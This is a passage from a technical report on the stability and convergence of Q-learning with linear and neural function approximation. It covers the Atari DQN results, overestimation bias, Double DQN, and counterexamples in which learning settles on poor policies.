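The theorems guarantee that the weights end up in a bounded set, but not where in the set or whether they converge, so the estimates can still be wrong. Mehta and Meyn (2026), in *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning*, prove that a single weight converges to one of finitely many solutions of the projected Bellman equation. With two weights, existing theory doesn't rule out that they circle forever.

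Mehta and Meyn also constructed an example that should be easy, because one of its two features is Q* itself and the weights (1, 0) are therefore exactly right. The example has two states, two actions and γ = 0.75, and the agent minimises costs instead of maximising rewards. The other feature is the optimal action value for a different set of costs. Under nearly greedy exploration, a second stable solution appears close to (0, 1). They ran Q-learning 500 times from a starting point between the two solutions, and about half the runs went to each.

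The wrong solution leads to the wrong action in one of the two states. From that state, the resulting policy has a total discounted cost of about 6.6, compared with 2.9 for the best policy. Learning can even end with the worst available policy, as a later example shows.

Acting completely at random would have solved this problem, since (1, 0) is then the only solution and learning converges to it. But more exploration can cause divergence in other problems. Mehta and Meyn give an example with one weight, in which the agent picks between two actions by a coin flip. Depending on the constants, the projected Bellman equation has one stable solution, none, or two. When it has two, the weight diverges to minus infinity from some starting values.

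There may be no fast, general remedy. Liu and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Kane and others that finding the best policy is NP-hard even when Q* is linear in the given features. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no efficient algorithm can solve all such problems.

### A test for convergence

Convergence may still be provable for a particular problem. Lee and Lim (2026), in *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, treat Q-learning as a system that switches between linear rules. As long as the greedy action in each state stays the same, the average update multiplies the weights by a fixed matrix and adds a constant. When a greedy action changes, the update uses a different matrix.

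Their test uses the joint spectral radius of these matrices, which is the fastest long-run growth rate per step that any sequence of them can produce. If this radius is below 1, the projected Bellman equation has exactly one solution and the averaged updates converge to it exponentially fast. Lee and Lim also derive error bounds for updates from random samples. These bounds assume independent draws from a fixed distribution, but an agent's successive states depend on each other.

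The two-state problem has one action and therefore only one matrix, which is the single number 1 + η(6γ − 5)/2 if the learner samples both states equally often. With η = 0.1, this number is 1.02 at γ = 0.9, which fails the test, and 0.99 at γ = 0.8, which passes. Larger problems are harder to check because each deterministic policy can contribute its own matrix, and twenty states with two actions each already allow about a million policies. Failing the test doesn't prove divergence, because Q-learning may never follow the worst sequence of matrices.

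Lee and Lim also give an example of divergence with a much simpler cause. A single state with feature 10 leads back to itself with zero reward. With γ = 0.9, the estimate is 10θ and the target is 9θ, so the difference is −θ. The update multiplies this difference by the learning rate, 0.5, and by the feature, which gives a change of −5θ, so θ becomes −4θ. The next two updates make it 16θ and then −64θ, and it continues to grow by a factor of four in magnitude with each update.

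The update moves θ in the right direction, but the step size is so large that it overshoots the target. Each update multiplies θ by 1 − 10η, so θ shrinks in magnitude for any positive learning rate η below 0.2 and reaches the correct value in one step at 0.1. In the two-state problem, however, when the learner updates only on the first transition, every positive learning rate makes θ grow.

Completely refitting the weights at each step avoids the overshoot in the one-state example, where it multiplies θ by 0.9, but it isn't safer in general. In another of Lee and Lim's examples, with features 1 and −10 and 99% of the samples from the first state, refitting multiplies θ by about −4 each time, while the averaged Q-learning update with a learning rate of 0.1 reaches the correct value in one step.

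## The deep Q-network that learned Atari games

Deep Q-learning combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning, the same combination that makes the estimates grow without bound in the two-state problem. It still learned to play dozens of video games. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained a deep Q-network (DQN) on seven games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. They reported stable training "despite lacking any theoretical convergence guarantees". Their 2015 paper, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, extended the method to 49 games and added a second network to compute targets. The description below follows the 2015 version.

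### From the screen to action values

The console produces colour images of 210 × 160 pixels, 60 times a second. A preprocessing step keeps only the brightness and shrinks each image to 84 × 84. It also merges each frame with the one before, because some Atari objects appear only in every other frame. The network's input is a stack of the last four processed images, because a single image doesn't show which way a ball is moving.

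This input consists of 28,224 numbers, but it only approximates the state of an MDP. An enemy that left the screen ten seconds ago may still affect what happens next, even though it no longer appears in the input.

The first three layers of the network are convolutional: they slide small filters across the image and respond to a pattern wherever it appears. A layer of 512 units follows, and then an output layer with one number per action. The games have between 4 and 18 actions, and a single pass through the network gives an estimate for each. The network has more than 1.5 million weights.

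### Playing and replaying

The agent plays ε-greedily. At first ε is 1, so every action is random. Over the first million frames, ε falls to 0.1, where it stays. The agent repeats each chosen action for four frames, which saves computation.

The program stores each transition (the state, action, reward and next state) in a replay buffer, which holds the most recent million. For each update of the weights, it draws 32 transitions from the buffer at random. Successive frames look almost alike, so training on them in order would show the network one situation at a time. The agent's behaviour also determines its data. If the best action is currently "left", most new data come from the left of the screen, and when the best action changes to "right", the data change with it. The buffer smooths out these swings by mixing data from many past behaviours. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis,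 2015) reports that performance deteriorated severely when DeepMind's researchers switched replay off. The drawback of replay is that the agent learns from the actions of its older policies, which makes the learning more off-policy.

Mnih and colleagues also counted any increase in the score as a reward of +1 and any decrease as −1 during training, which let them use the same learning rate for every game. But the agent then can't distinguish a target worth 10 points from one worth 1,000, so even acting on the exact Q* for these rewards might not give the highest score.

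### One update of the weights

For each of the 32 transitions, the program computes a target:

y = r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′,a′; θ⁻)

If the transition ended the episode, the target is just r. The discount factor is 0.99. The symbol θ⁻ stands for the weights of the target network, an older copy of the network in training, whose own weights are θ. The loss is the average over the batch of

(y − Q(s,a; θ))²

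Suppose r is 1, the target network's largest output for the next state is 20, and the current estimate is 20.3. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 20 = 20.8, so the error is 0.5 and the update should raise the estimate. Gradient descent holds y constant and changes θ in the direction that reduces the loss most steeply. The program limits errors to between −1 and 1 when it computes this step, so a few outliers can't move the weights far.

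Every few thousand updates, the program copies θ into θ⁻. Without this delay, an update that raises Q(s,a) often also raises the estimates for the next state, because the two screens look similar, and this raises the target. The same feedback makes θ grow in the two-state problem.

A target network slows that growth but doesn't prevent it. Suppose that in the two-state problem γ = 0.99, both states are sampled equally, and the learner fits its targets as well as it can before each copy. Each copy then multiplies θ by 1.188, so a starting value of 1 becomes about 30 million after 100 copies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point about this example.

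### The Atari results

The 2013 network beat earlier learning methods on six of its seven games and a human expert on three. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, it averaged 168 points against the expert's 31. In Seaquest, a submarine game, it averaged 1,705 against the expert's 28,010.

In 2015, Mnih and colleagues trained a separate network for each of 49 games, using the same design and settings. Each network trained on about 38 days of play. DQN outperformed the best earlier learning methods on 43 games. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a professional games tester scores 100%, it reached at least 75% on 29 games. In Breakout, it learned to dig a tunnel through the side of the wall so that the ball bounced around behind the wall and destroyed many bricks. Games that need long plans, such as Montezuma's Revenge, remained a major challenge.

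These scores come from 30 test episodes per game, each up to five minutes long. If an agent avoided a particular mistake in all 30, we could say with 95% confidence only that it makes the mistake in fewer than about 10% of such episodes. Ruling out the mistake in every episode would require a proof, which DQN's training doesn't provide.

### Correcting one estimate moves the others

Each gradient step changes weights that all the estimates share. Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, worked out the effect on the estimates themselves. With i and j standing for pairs of state and action, a small step with learning rate η changes the estimate for pair i by approximately

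η · Σⱼ K(i,j) · ρ(j) · [ (BQ)(j) − Q(j) ]

B is the Bellman optimality operator, so the square brackets contain the correction to the estimate for pair j. ρ(j) is the share of the replay buffer taken up by pair j. K(i,j) is the inner product of the gradients of the estimates for i and j with respect to the weights, and it measures how strongly a correction to the estimate for j changes the estimate for i. The analysis leaves out the target network.

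For a table, K(i,j) is 1 if i and j are the same pair and 0 otherwise. In the two-state problem, the estimates are θ and 2θ, with gradients 1 and 2, so K is 1 for the first state with itself, 2 between the states, and 4 for the second state with itself. A correction to the first state's estimate therefore moves the second state's estimate twice as far.

The formula also shows when an update is still a contraction. Take two sets of estimates that differ by at most d. Pair i's own correction reduces their difference at i in proportion to (1 − γ)d. The correction for another pair j can work against this in proportion to (1 + γ)d, because the difference in its target can be as large as γd and the difference in its estimate as large as d, with opposite signs. The update therefore shrinks the largest difference if, for every pair i,

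(1 + γ) · Σ over j≠i of |K(i,j)| ρ(j) < (1 − γ) · K(i,i) ρ(i)

and the learning rate is small enough to avoid overshooting, which means that η K(i,i) ρ(i) is below 1.

At γ = 0.99 the two factors are 1.99 and 0.01, so the combined influence of all other pairs on an estimate must stay below 1/199, or about 0.5%, of the pair's own influence. If there are 1,000 other pairs and the buffer contains all pairs equally often, the average influence of each must be below 1/199,000 of the pair's own. A network that met this condition would behave almost like a table and lose most of the benefit of generalising.

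Achiam and colleagues call the condition extremely restrictive, and failing it doesn't prove divergence. At γ = 0.8 the limit is 1/9. In the two-state problem with equal sampling, the second state's influence on the first is twice the first state's own, far above that limit, yet θ shrinks to the correct value.

Even where the condition holds, the proof covers only linear function approximation, where K is constant. In a neural network, K changes as the weights change. The condition also requires every state-action pair to appear in the buffer, which is impossible for Atari images. Pairs that never appear still have estimates, and updates for other pairs change them. If these estimates drift upward, bootstrapping can spread the error to pairs that do appear.

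Achiam and colleagues measured K in newly initialised networks for simulated robots. Interference between pairs, relative to each pair's influence on itself, grew with the number of layers and was usually largest with rectifier units, which DQN uses. They also designed an algorithm that cancels the interference within each batch. It trained well on several robot tasks without a target network, but occasionally diverged with rectifier units.

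### A loss with moving targets

When a network learns to label photographs, the labels are fixed in advance, so a falling loss means its outputs are getting closer to them. DQN instead computes its targets using a periodically updated copy of its own weights, called the target network. Between updates, the targets stay fixed and training is an ordinary fitting problem. Each update changes the targets, so the loss can jump even if the estimates are improving.

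The loss can also be zero when the agent has learned nothing. If random play never scores in a game, every reward in the buffer is 0, and a network that outputs 0 for every action has a loss of zero. Montezuma's Revenge comes close to this. In the 2018 experiments by van Hasselt and colleagues, the configuration with the best overall results averaged 1 point in that game.

Conversely, perfect estimates can have a large loss if the environment is random. If an action ends the episode with a reward of 0 or 2, each with probability one half, the correct estimate is 1, and the squared error is 1 every time. The expected loss is the squared difference between the estimate and the mean target, plus the variance of the target. It is impossible to tell from a single transition how much of its error is due to chance.

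### Average error and largest error

Suppose that someone could remove the noise and measure the Bellman error itself. If it is at most δ for every state and action, the greedy policy loses at most

2δ / (1 − γ)

compared with the best policy. This improves on the bound of 2δ/(1 − γ)² from the start of the report, which came from chaining two separate results. The direct proof takes three steps:

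1. Let d be the largest difference between the estimates Q and the optimal values Q*. Q is within δ of BQ. Since B leaves Q* unchanged and shrinks differences by γ, BQ is within γd of Q*. So d ≤ δ + γd, which gives d ≤ δ/(1 − γ).
2. Let π be the greedy policy for Q, and let Qπ be its true action values. Define a second operator that works like B but uses π's action in the next state instead of the maximum. Applied to Q, it gives the same result as B, because π picks the action with the largest estimate. It also shrinks differences by γ, and it leaves Qπ unchanged. The argument in step 1 then shows that Q is within δ/(1 − γ) of Qπ.
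3. In any state, the best possible return is at most the largest estimate plus δ/(1 − γ). The return of π is at least the largest estimate minus δ/(1 − γ). The difference is at most 2δ/(1 − γ).

With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 2. This would be a strong guarantee in DQN's setting, where rewards are between −1 and 1 and returns therefore lie between −100 and 100.

But DQN minimises the mean squared error. If one sampled state in 10,000 has an error of 10, it adds only 10²/10,000 = 0.01 to that mean, which is easy to miss. The bound, however, rises from 2 to 2,000. When returns lie between −100 and 100, no policy can lose more than 200, so a bound of 2,000 is useless. A single error of 1 in any state is enough to make the bound useless.

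The bound is a worst case, but a single error of 1 can cause about half that loss. Suppose a starting state has two actions. "Go" gives no immediate reward but leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever, so "go" is worth 0.99 × 100 = 99. "Wait" gives no reward and returns to the starting state. A network estimates the value of "wait" as 100, and its other estimates are exact. The target for "wait" is 0.99 × 100 = 99, so the Bellman error is 1. A greedy agent waits forever and loses the whole 99. If this state-action pair makes up one in 10,000 sampled transitions, it adds 0.0001 to the mean squared error.

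Further training would correct this mistake, because each wait produces a target below the estimate. DQN can correct itself this way because it learns from its own behaviour, which helps explain why it works as well as it does. But this correction happens only in states the agent reaches during training, and it stops when training ends. Finding the largest error would require searching all possible game states, using a model of the game to compute the correct targets.

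### Training against the largest error

Some researchers have changed the loss to put more weight on large errors. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) study attacks that slightly alter the input image. They prove that in some problems the estimates can be arbitrarily close to Q* on average, and lead to wrong actions in only a tiny share of states, yet every state has one of those bad states nearby. In the same problems, this cannot happen if the largest error is small enough.

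The true largest error is out of reach, so their method, CAR-DQN, makes two substitutions. For each sampled transition it considers the worst error over all slightly altered versions of the image. It then takes a weighted average over the batch, with more weight on the larger errors. They tested it on four Atari games, with attacks that could change each pixel by at most one brightness level out of 255:

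| Game | Ordinary loss, no attack | Ordinary loss, attack | Worst nearby image, equal weights, attack | CAR-DQN, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | −21 | 20.7 | 21 |
| Freeway | 33.9 | 0 | 30.9 | 33.2 |
| BankHeist | 1,326 | 27 | 1,316 | 1,357 |
| RoadRunner | 43,795 | 0 | 36,760 | 48,230 |

Changes too small for a person to notice reduced the ordinary network's Pong score from perfect to the worst possible. CAR-DQN resisted the attack in all four games. Most of the improvement appears in the fourth column, so it comes mainly from considering nearby images. Giving extra weight to the largest errors in the batch adds less, and helps most in RoadRunner. Using only the largest error in each batch lowered the RoadRunner score to about 25,000.

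Li and colleagues also calculated how often the chosen action provably stays the same under any such change to the image. It did in 95% to 98% of the frames encountered in play for CAR-DQN, and in none for the ordinary network. This is a step-wise guarantee for those frames, but it doesn't bound the Bellman error in states outside the batches, so it gives no limit on lost reward.

### Why the maximum inflates the estimates

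Errors in the estimates can bias the target upward, because it uses the largest estimate. Suppose two actions are both worth 0 and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low, with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but the larger of the two is 1 three times out of four and −1 otherwise, which averages 0.5. The bias usually grows with the number of actions. If the errors are uniform between −1 and 1, it is (m − 1)/(m + 1) for m actions, or about 0.89 for the 18 actions of some Atari games.

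van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, proved that the source of the errors doesn't matter. Take m actions of equal true value, with errors that average to zero across the actions and have a mean square of C. The largest estimate is then too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). Neither randomness in the game nor an inflexible network is necessary.

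Bootstrapping then accumulates the bias. A one-time offset fades, but if the maximum adds a new bias b at every step, the offset c converges to the solution of c = γ(c + b), which is 99b when γ = 0.99. A bias of 0.1 per step therefore becomes an overestimate of 9.9. In practice the bias differs between states and actions, so it can also change which action has the highest estimated value.

To measure this, van Hasselt and colleagues compared DQN's estimates in six Atari games with the returns its trained policies earned. The estimates were consistently too high. In two games the overestimation was extreme, and scores fell when it began. In the 2013 paper, Mnih and colleagues had noted that the average predicted value rose much more smoothly than the score during training, and offered predicted value as a more stable measure of progress. The later results weaken the case for that measure,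 because predicted value can rise smoothly while becoming less accurate.

The remedy is to choose the next action with one set of estimates and evaluate it with another. In the example with two worthless actions, a second, independent set of estimates would give the chosen action an average value of 0, which is correct. Double DQN approximates this with the two networks that DQN already has:

y = r + γ · Q(s′, a*; θ⁻), where a* is the action with the largest Q(s′,a; θ)

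The current network chooses the action, and the target network evaluates it. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that this brought the estimates much closer to the actual returns and raised the scores in several games.

The target network is an old copy of the current one, so their errors are related and some overestimation remains. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, instead trained two sets of estimates and used each to evaluate the other's targets. The two share most of a network but have separate outputs and learn from different batches. This method reduced overestimation further and outperformed Double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games, but it doesn't bound the overestimation that remains.

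### How often training diverges

The largest study of divergence in DQN is a 2018 paper by van Hasselt and colleagues. They ran 336 combinations of settings three times on each of 57 Atari games, for 57,456 runs in total. The combinations differed in how they computed targets, how many real rewards each target included before bootstrapping, the size of the network and how they sampled from the replay buffer.

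With rewards limited to between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no true value can exceed 100 in magnitude. The researchers counted a run as "soft divergence" if any estimate went beyond this. None of the runs grew without limit, as θ does in the two-state problem, but impossible estimates were common:

- When the current network both chose and evaluated the next action, 61% of runs went beyond 100. With a target network choosing the action and the current network evaluating it, the share fell to 33%. Double DQN's targets reduced it to about 10%, and DQN's own targets were also among the most stable.
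- Without a target network, targets with one real reward went beyond 100 in 94% of runs. With ten real rewards, which reduces the influence of bootstrapping, the share was 21%.
- Larger networks were less stable when there was no target network, with 67% of runs affected against 53% for small ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a more flexible network should behave more like a table.
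- Sampling transitions with large errors more often makes the data more off-policy. The strongest version raised the share from 2% to 23% with Double DQN's targets.

Estimates often rose above a million and then fell back below 100. The researchers reproduced this pattern in the two-state problem by adding a second parameter u, which makes the estimates θ(1 + u) and θ(2 + u). With both states sampled equally, the values first grow and then converge to 0. Extra parameters can therefore let the estimates recover when those of the one-parameter version would not, although this is one example and not a theorem about networks.

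Runs with impossible estimates tended to score worse, but some with estimates around 1,000 still scored reasonably well, presumably because the estimates ranked the actions in roughly the right order. The setting with the best overall scores used no target network, but it included ten real rewards in each target.

The threshold of 100 is generous because achievable values are usually far lower, so an estimate of 90 for a state worth 20 would count as stable. Each run also lasted only about 20 million frames, a tenth of the usual length. The results show that the common variants of DQN rarely fail in the most dramatic way on these games, and they are useful for choosing settings. They don't guarantee that DQN will avoid such failures on a new task, or on another run of an old one.

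### Stability research in 2026

Researchers are still working on the problem of instability. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, a paper from August 2026, attributes it to three interacting causes: bootstrapping amplifies biased estimates, small errors change which action looks best, and long training on replayed data can leave a network less able to learn. The paper argues for controlling all three together instead of adding separate fixes.

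Theory has advanced further for linear estimates. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) studies when copying the weights at intervals makes the learner converge exactly, without the truncated estimates that an earlier guarantee relied on. Long intervals aren't enough in every problem, since in the two-state problem they lead to the factor of 1.188 per copy. For neural networks, a 2023 theorem, summarised in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gives conditions under which DQN converges. One condition is that some setting of the network's weights represents the true Q exactly.

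## A two-state problem in which learning settles on the worst policy

When a deep Q-network performs badly, the usual remedies are more data and a more flexible network. Gopalan and Thoppe (2022), in *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration*, asked whether a learner with enough data and a flexible enough network will reliably find the best policy, or at least improve on the policy it starts with. Their counterexamples, which have only two states and two actions, show that neither is guaranteed.

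### Three runs from the same start

The first experiment keeps DQN's replay buffer, target network and ε-greedy exploration, but replaces the neural network with a linear function of two features. The first feature is Q* itself, so the function gives every action its exact value when the weights are (1, 0). Gopalan and Thoppe also chose starting weights whose greedy policy was already optimal.

Three runs of the learner started from these weights and differed only in their random samples. One ended at the best policy, one settled on a worse policy, and one kept switching between two bad policies. The estimates stayed bounded in all three.

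### Regions and landmarks

The two weights define a point in a plane, and each point has a greedy policy. Gopalan and Thoppe divide the plane into four regions according to that policy. Each region is a wedge with its tip at the origin, because doubling both weights doesn't change which action looks best.

Everywhere in a region, the agent explores in the same way and the maximum in the target picks the same actions. The average update is therefore a linear function of the weights, and it is zero at a single point, which Gopalan and Thoppe call a landmark. In this problem, the average update in each region moves the weights towards that region's landmark, which may lie in a different region.

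The published parameters determine everything in the table below. A label such as 2-1 stands for the policy that takes action 2 in state 1 and action 1 in state 2.

| Greedy policy | Return from state 1 | Return from state 2 | Landmark | Region that contains the landmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-1 (best) | 2.58 | 1.91 | (1, 0) | 2-1 |
| 2-2 | 0.39 | −0.55 | (0.23, −0.59) | 2-2 |
| 1-1 | −1.34 | −1.52 | (−0.61, −0.14) | 1-2 |
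| 1-2 (worst) | −2.38 | −2.76 | (−1.18, 0.69) | 1-1 |

The landmarks of 2-1 and 2-2 each lie in their own region. Weights that come close to either landmark stay close to it, so learning can get stuck at 2-2 even though a perfect set of weights exists elsewhere in the plane.

The other two regions trap the weights differently. Policy 1-1 pulls the weights into the region of 1-2, which pulls them back. They end up on the border between the two, near (−1.07, 0.20), where the pulls point in exactly opposite directions. The pull on the 1-1 side is about 8.5 times as strong, so the weights spend only about a tenth of the updates there. As the learning rate falls, the weights settle down, but the greedy policy keeps switching because both actions have an estimate of −1.70 in state 2 and the smallest change reverses their order.

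A single number can behave the same way. Suppose each update subtracts a small step from θ when θ is positive and adds one otherwise. With shrinking steps, θ converges to 0, although the update is never zero. An ordinary differential equation can't describe this, so Gopalan and Thoppe use a differential inclusion, which allows a set of directions at a point. On a border, that set contains every weighted average of the update directions on either side.

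The jump at the border comes from the data. Two actions have equal estimates there, so the maximum in the target changes smoothly across the border. But ε-greedy exploration switches abruptly from mostly taking one action to mostly taking the other, and the mix of states and actions in the training data changes with it. If the agent gathered its data with a fixed policy, the pull would change direction gradually.

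### Which outcomes are possible

In 1999, Sutton listed this kind of behaviour as an open problem for SARSA, a relative of Q-learning whose target uses the action the agent actually takes next. He described weights that "chatter in the neighborhood of a good policy" and asked what anyone could guarantee about that policy's quality. In Gopalan and Thoppe's experiment, the weights chatter between the two worst policies.

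Gopalan and Thoppe also proved a general theorem about linear Q-learning and SARSA with ε-greedy exploration. If the weights stay bounded, they converge with probability 1 to a set in which solutions of the differential inclusion can stay forever, such as a landmark in its own region or a point on a border. The theorem assumes that every ε-greedy policy keeps visiting all the states, no feature is redundant, and the learning rates decay suitably. It covers an idealised replay buffer and a target network that follows the current weights quickly.

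The differential inclusion doesn't depend on the length of the replay buffer, how often the target network updates, or the learning rates. Tuning them can change which trap a run falls into, but it can't remove the traps. In the three-run experiment, the learning rate was 2/n at update n, so the first few steps were large enough to move the weights into another region. With small steps from the beginning, a run that started close to (1, 0) would stay there, but choosing that starting point requires already knowing roughly where the right weights are.

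Tabular Q-learning has no such traps. The Bellman optimality operator reduces the largest error whatever the greedy policy is, so the estimates move closer to Q* in every region. Gopalan and Thoppe use this to prove that tabular Q-learning converges to Q* under ε-greedy exploration, a case Zhang's Lean theorem does not cover.

### Every run ends at the worst policy

The second problem also has two states, two actions and two features, with γ = 0.75 and ε = 0.1. This time the features can't represent Q* exactly, but they can still represent the best policy. For example, the weights (−0.1, −1) rank the actions correctly in both states.

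| Greedy policy | Return from state 1 | Return from state 2 | Landmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-1 (best) | −0.34 | 0.72 | (−0.56, 0.10) |
| 1-2 | −0.56 | 0.38 | (−0.85, 0.17) |
| 2-2 | −4.16 | −1.28 | (−3.19, −1.72) |
| 2-1 (worst) | −4.36 | −1.86 | (−2.05, −2.75) |

All four landmarks lie in the region of 2-1, the worst policy. A run that starts at (−0.1, −1) therefore follows the best policy at first, then drifts out of its region and ends at the worst one. Starting somewhere else or training for longer doesn't prevent this.

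The learner stays at the worst policy because it has little data on the action it undervalues. In state 1, it chooses action 2, which it values at −3.78, over action 1, which it values at −4.63. The true value of taking action 1 once and then continuing with the same policy is −2.66, much better than action 2's true value of −4.36. But the learner tries action 1 in state 1 only when it explores, so these samples make up less than 4% of the data, and the fit depends mostly on the rest.

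In *Does DQN Learn?*, a later version of the study, Gopalan and Thoppe conclude that DQN has a "non-trivial probability" of producing a policy worse than the initial one. Their conclusion doesn't predict how often DQN will fail on a new task, and the Atari networks played far better than random.

### When there is exactly one solution

A landmark in its own region is a solution of the projected Bellman equation, which linear Q-learning is meant to solve. The first problem has two such solutions and the second has one. In *Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation, linear Q-learning*, Lim and Lee (2025) looked for conditions under which a solution exists and is unique. They later proposed the convergence test based on the joint spectral radius.

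Their main condition concerns the matrix that multiplies the weights in the average update. In each row, the diagonal entry must be negative, and its magnitude must exceed the sum of the other entries' magnitudes, so that each weight's tendency to correct itself outweighs the combined influence of the other weights on it. If this holds for every greedy policy, and the data are independent samples from a fixed distribution, then there is exactly one solution and Q-learning converges to it with probability 1.

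A table always meets this condition. With function approximation, the condition becomes harder to meet as features are added, because each row has more entries. Checking it also requires the environment's transition probabilities, which Q-learning was designed not to need.

Adding a term to the update that pulls every weight towards zero with strength η can make the condition hold. With p features, each below 1/√p in magnitude, any η above 3 is enough. But the term also changes the solution. In the one-state example with a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.9, the correct estimate is 10. With a single feature close to 1 and η = 3, the estimate converges to about 1/(0.1 + 3), or 0.32.

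Even without this distortion, uniqueness doesn't guarantee a good policy, and Lim and Lee give an example in which Q-learning converges to a suboptimal one. They also show that ε-greedy exploration complicates the picture, in two problems that each have one state and two actions:

- In the first, the rewards are 0.5 and 0.48, γ is 0.99, and both the agent's actions and the learning targets are ε-greedy. Depending on ε, the projected Bellman equation has no solution, one solution or several. The condition on the matrix holds, so the missing solution is due to the jump in the data at the border.
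- In the second, the rewards are −0.1 and −0.78. For ε below about 0.1, there is one solution, and it gives the wrong action. Above that threshold, a second solution appears that gives the right action, but it is unstable, so Q-learning can't converge to it.

### Convergence proofs with a fixed behaviour policy

Other researchers have proved that Q-learning does converge with function approximation, including neural networks. Most of these proofs avoid the jump at the border by assuming that the agent gathers its data with one fixed policy.

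The condition in several of them goes back to *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro, 2008), which covers linear estimates. The condition requires that, on average over the states the fixed policy visits, the square of the estimate for the action the agent takes exceed γ² times the square of the largest estimate in the state. This must hold for every possible setting of the weights.

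This condition is demanding. If the features are flexible enough to give one action in one state an estimate of 1 and everything else an estimate of 0, the agent must take that action in that state with probability above γ². Since the same applies to every action, the condition can hold with two actions only if γ is below about 0.71, and with the 18 actions of some Atari games only if γ is below about 0.24. DQN uses 0.99. Failing the condition does not prove that learning will fail to converge, however, because Q-learning with a table has the same flexibility and still converges.

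Fan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Deep Q-Learning*, studied a simplified version of DQN called fitted Q-iteration. Each round fits a network fully to targets computed from the previous network, much as if DQN trained to completion between updates of its target network. They bound the error of the result for sparse networks of rectifier units. Xu and Gu (2019) point out in *A Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Learning with Neural Network Function Approximation* that the proof assumes independent samples from a fixed distribution. Ordinary DQN violates this assumption because its replay buffer fills with data from a policy that keeps changing.

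Xu and Gu's own theorem allows successive samples to depend on each other, and it covers networks with any number of layers. The error bound contains a term that shrinks like 1/√T after T updates, so halving that term takes four times as many updates. Another term, which doesn't shrink, reflects how closely the permitted networks can approximate Q*. The theorem has four main assumptions:

- The agent follows one fixed policy throughout training.
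- Under that policy, the agent's state quickly becomes independent of where it started.
- The policy meets a condition similar to that of Melo and colleagues.
- The network is very wide, and after each update the algorithm moves the weights back if they have strayed too far from their random starting values.

Under the last assumption, the network behaves almost like a linear function whose features are its gradients at the start of training. The influence of one estimate on another, which Achiam and colleagues found to change during training, then stays nearly constant. This makes the proof possible, but it also removes the ability to learn new features, which is much of what distinguishes a deep network from a linear function. A very wide network is also nearly as flexible as a table, which makes the third assumption hard to satisfy.

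For a given network, the user knows whether the behaviour policy was fixed and can measure how far the weights moved. The first assumption fails for a DQN with ε-greedy exploration. Even when all four assumptions hold, the theorem bounds the average error on data from the fixed policy, and that bound doesn't limit how much reward the greedy policy might lose.

### Proofs that let the policy change

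Ramaswamy and Hüllermeier (2021), in *Deep Q-Learning*, let the agent's behaviour depend on the network, as it does in practice. They conclude that training minimises the squared Bellman error over the distribution of states and actions that training produces in the long run. This fits the common observation that a trained network performs well in some tests and badly in others, since the theorem gives no guarantee for situations that are rare in that distribution.

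The word "minimises" needs care because their update holds the target constant, as DQN's does, so the theorem is about points where the average update is zero. In the linear case, the worst policy's landmark in the second problem is such a point.

Ramaswamy and Hüllermeier are only partly right to describe their assumptions as practical and verifiable. Anyone can check whether a network uses smooth activation functions, a requirement that excludes the rectifier units in DQN. The learning rates are also known. But the proof assumes that the weights remain bounded forever, which a finite training run can't establish. It also assumes that the next state and the reward depend continuously on the current state. This assumption fails when a tiny difference in a ball's position determines whether it hits or misses a paddle.

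*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* summarises a 2023 theorem with a stronger conclusion. The theorem covers DQN trained by gradient descent and bounds the largest error, as Singh and Yee's result requires. The bound shrinks like 1/√N, where N is the size of the replay buffer. If the largest error were equal to 1/√N, a buffer of a million transitions would keep it to 0.001, and at γ = 0.99 the greedy policy would lose at most 0.2. But the bound also includes a constant that depends on the problem, so a user can't calculate an actual error from the rate alone.

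The theorem's condition that the network can represent the true Q exactly is also impossible to verify without knowing the true Q. The condition is not sufficient by itself, because the linear function in Gopalan and Thoppe's first experiment met the same requirement and two of the three runs still failed.

There is some progress on the narrower question of whether a network can come close to Q*. The 2025 paper *Deep neural networks can provably solve Bellman equations for Markov decision processes* shows that, for rewards with a suitable structure, the size of network needed grows only polynomially with the number of state variables and the accuracy required. In these cases a network of manageable size can approximate Q* well, but the result doesn't show that Q-learning will find the right weights.

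### Changing the update instead

Full-gradient DQN, which Avrachenkov and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a different approach to convergence. Ordinary DQN holds the target constant when it computes the gradient, so its updates don't descend any fixed loss. Full-gradient DQN differentiates the target as well, so training becomes gradient descent on the Bellman error.

In the two-state problem from earlier in the report, where the estimates are θ and 2θ, the ordinary update on the first transition multiplies θ by 1.098 at η = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. The full-gradient update multiplies it by

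1 − η(2γ − 1)² = 0.904

so θ shrinks to the correct value of 0.

The method has trouble with random environments because a single squared error includes the variance of the target. Differentiating the target pushes the estimated values of the possible next states closer together, even if their true values differ, because this reduces the variance. Full-gradient DQN therefore averages the error over stored transitions with the same state and action before squaring it, but such repeats are rare when the states are images.

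Its convergence proof again assumes bounded weights, and it shows convergence only to a point where the gradient of the average Bellman error is zero, though the error itself may not be. A user could estimate the error from stored data, but a small average wouldn't guarantee a good policy. In the earlier example of an agent that waits forever, the mean squared error was 0.0001, yet the agent lost the entire return of 99.

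## ACAS Xu: checking networks that score aircraft manoeuvres

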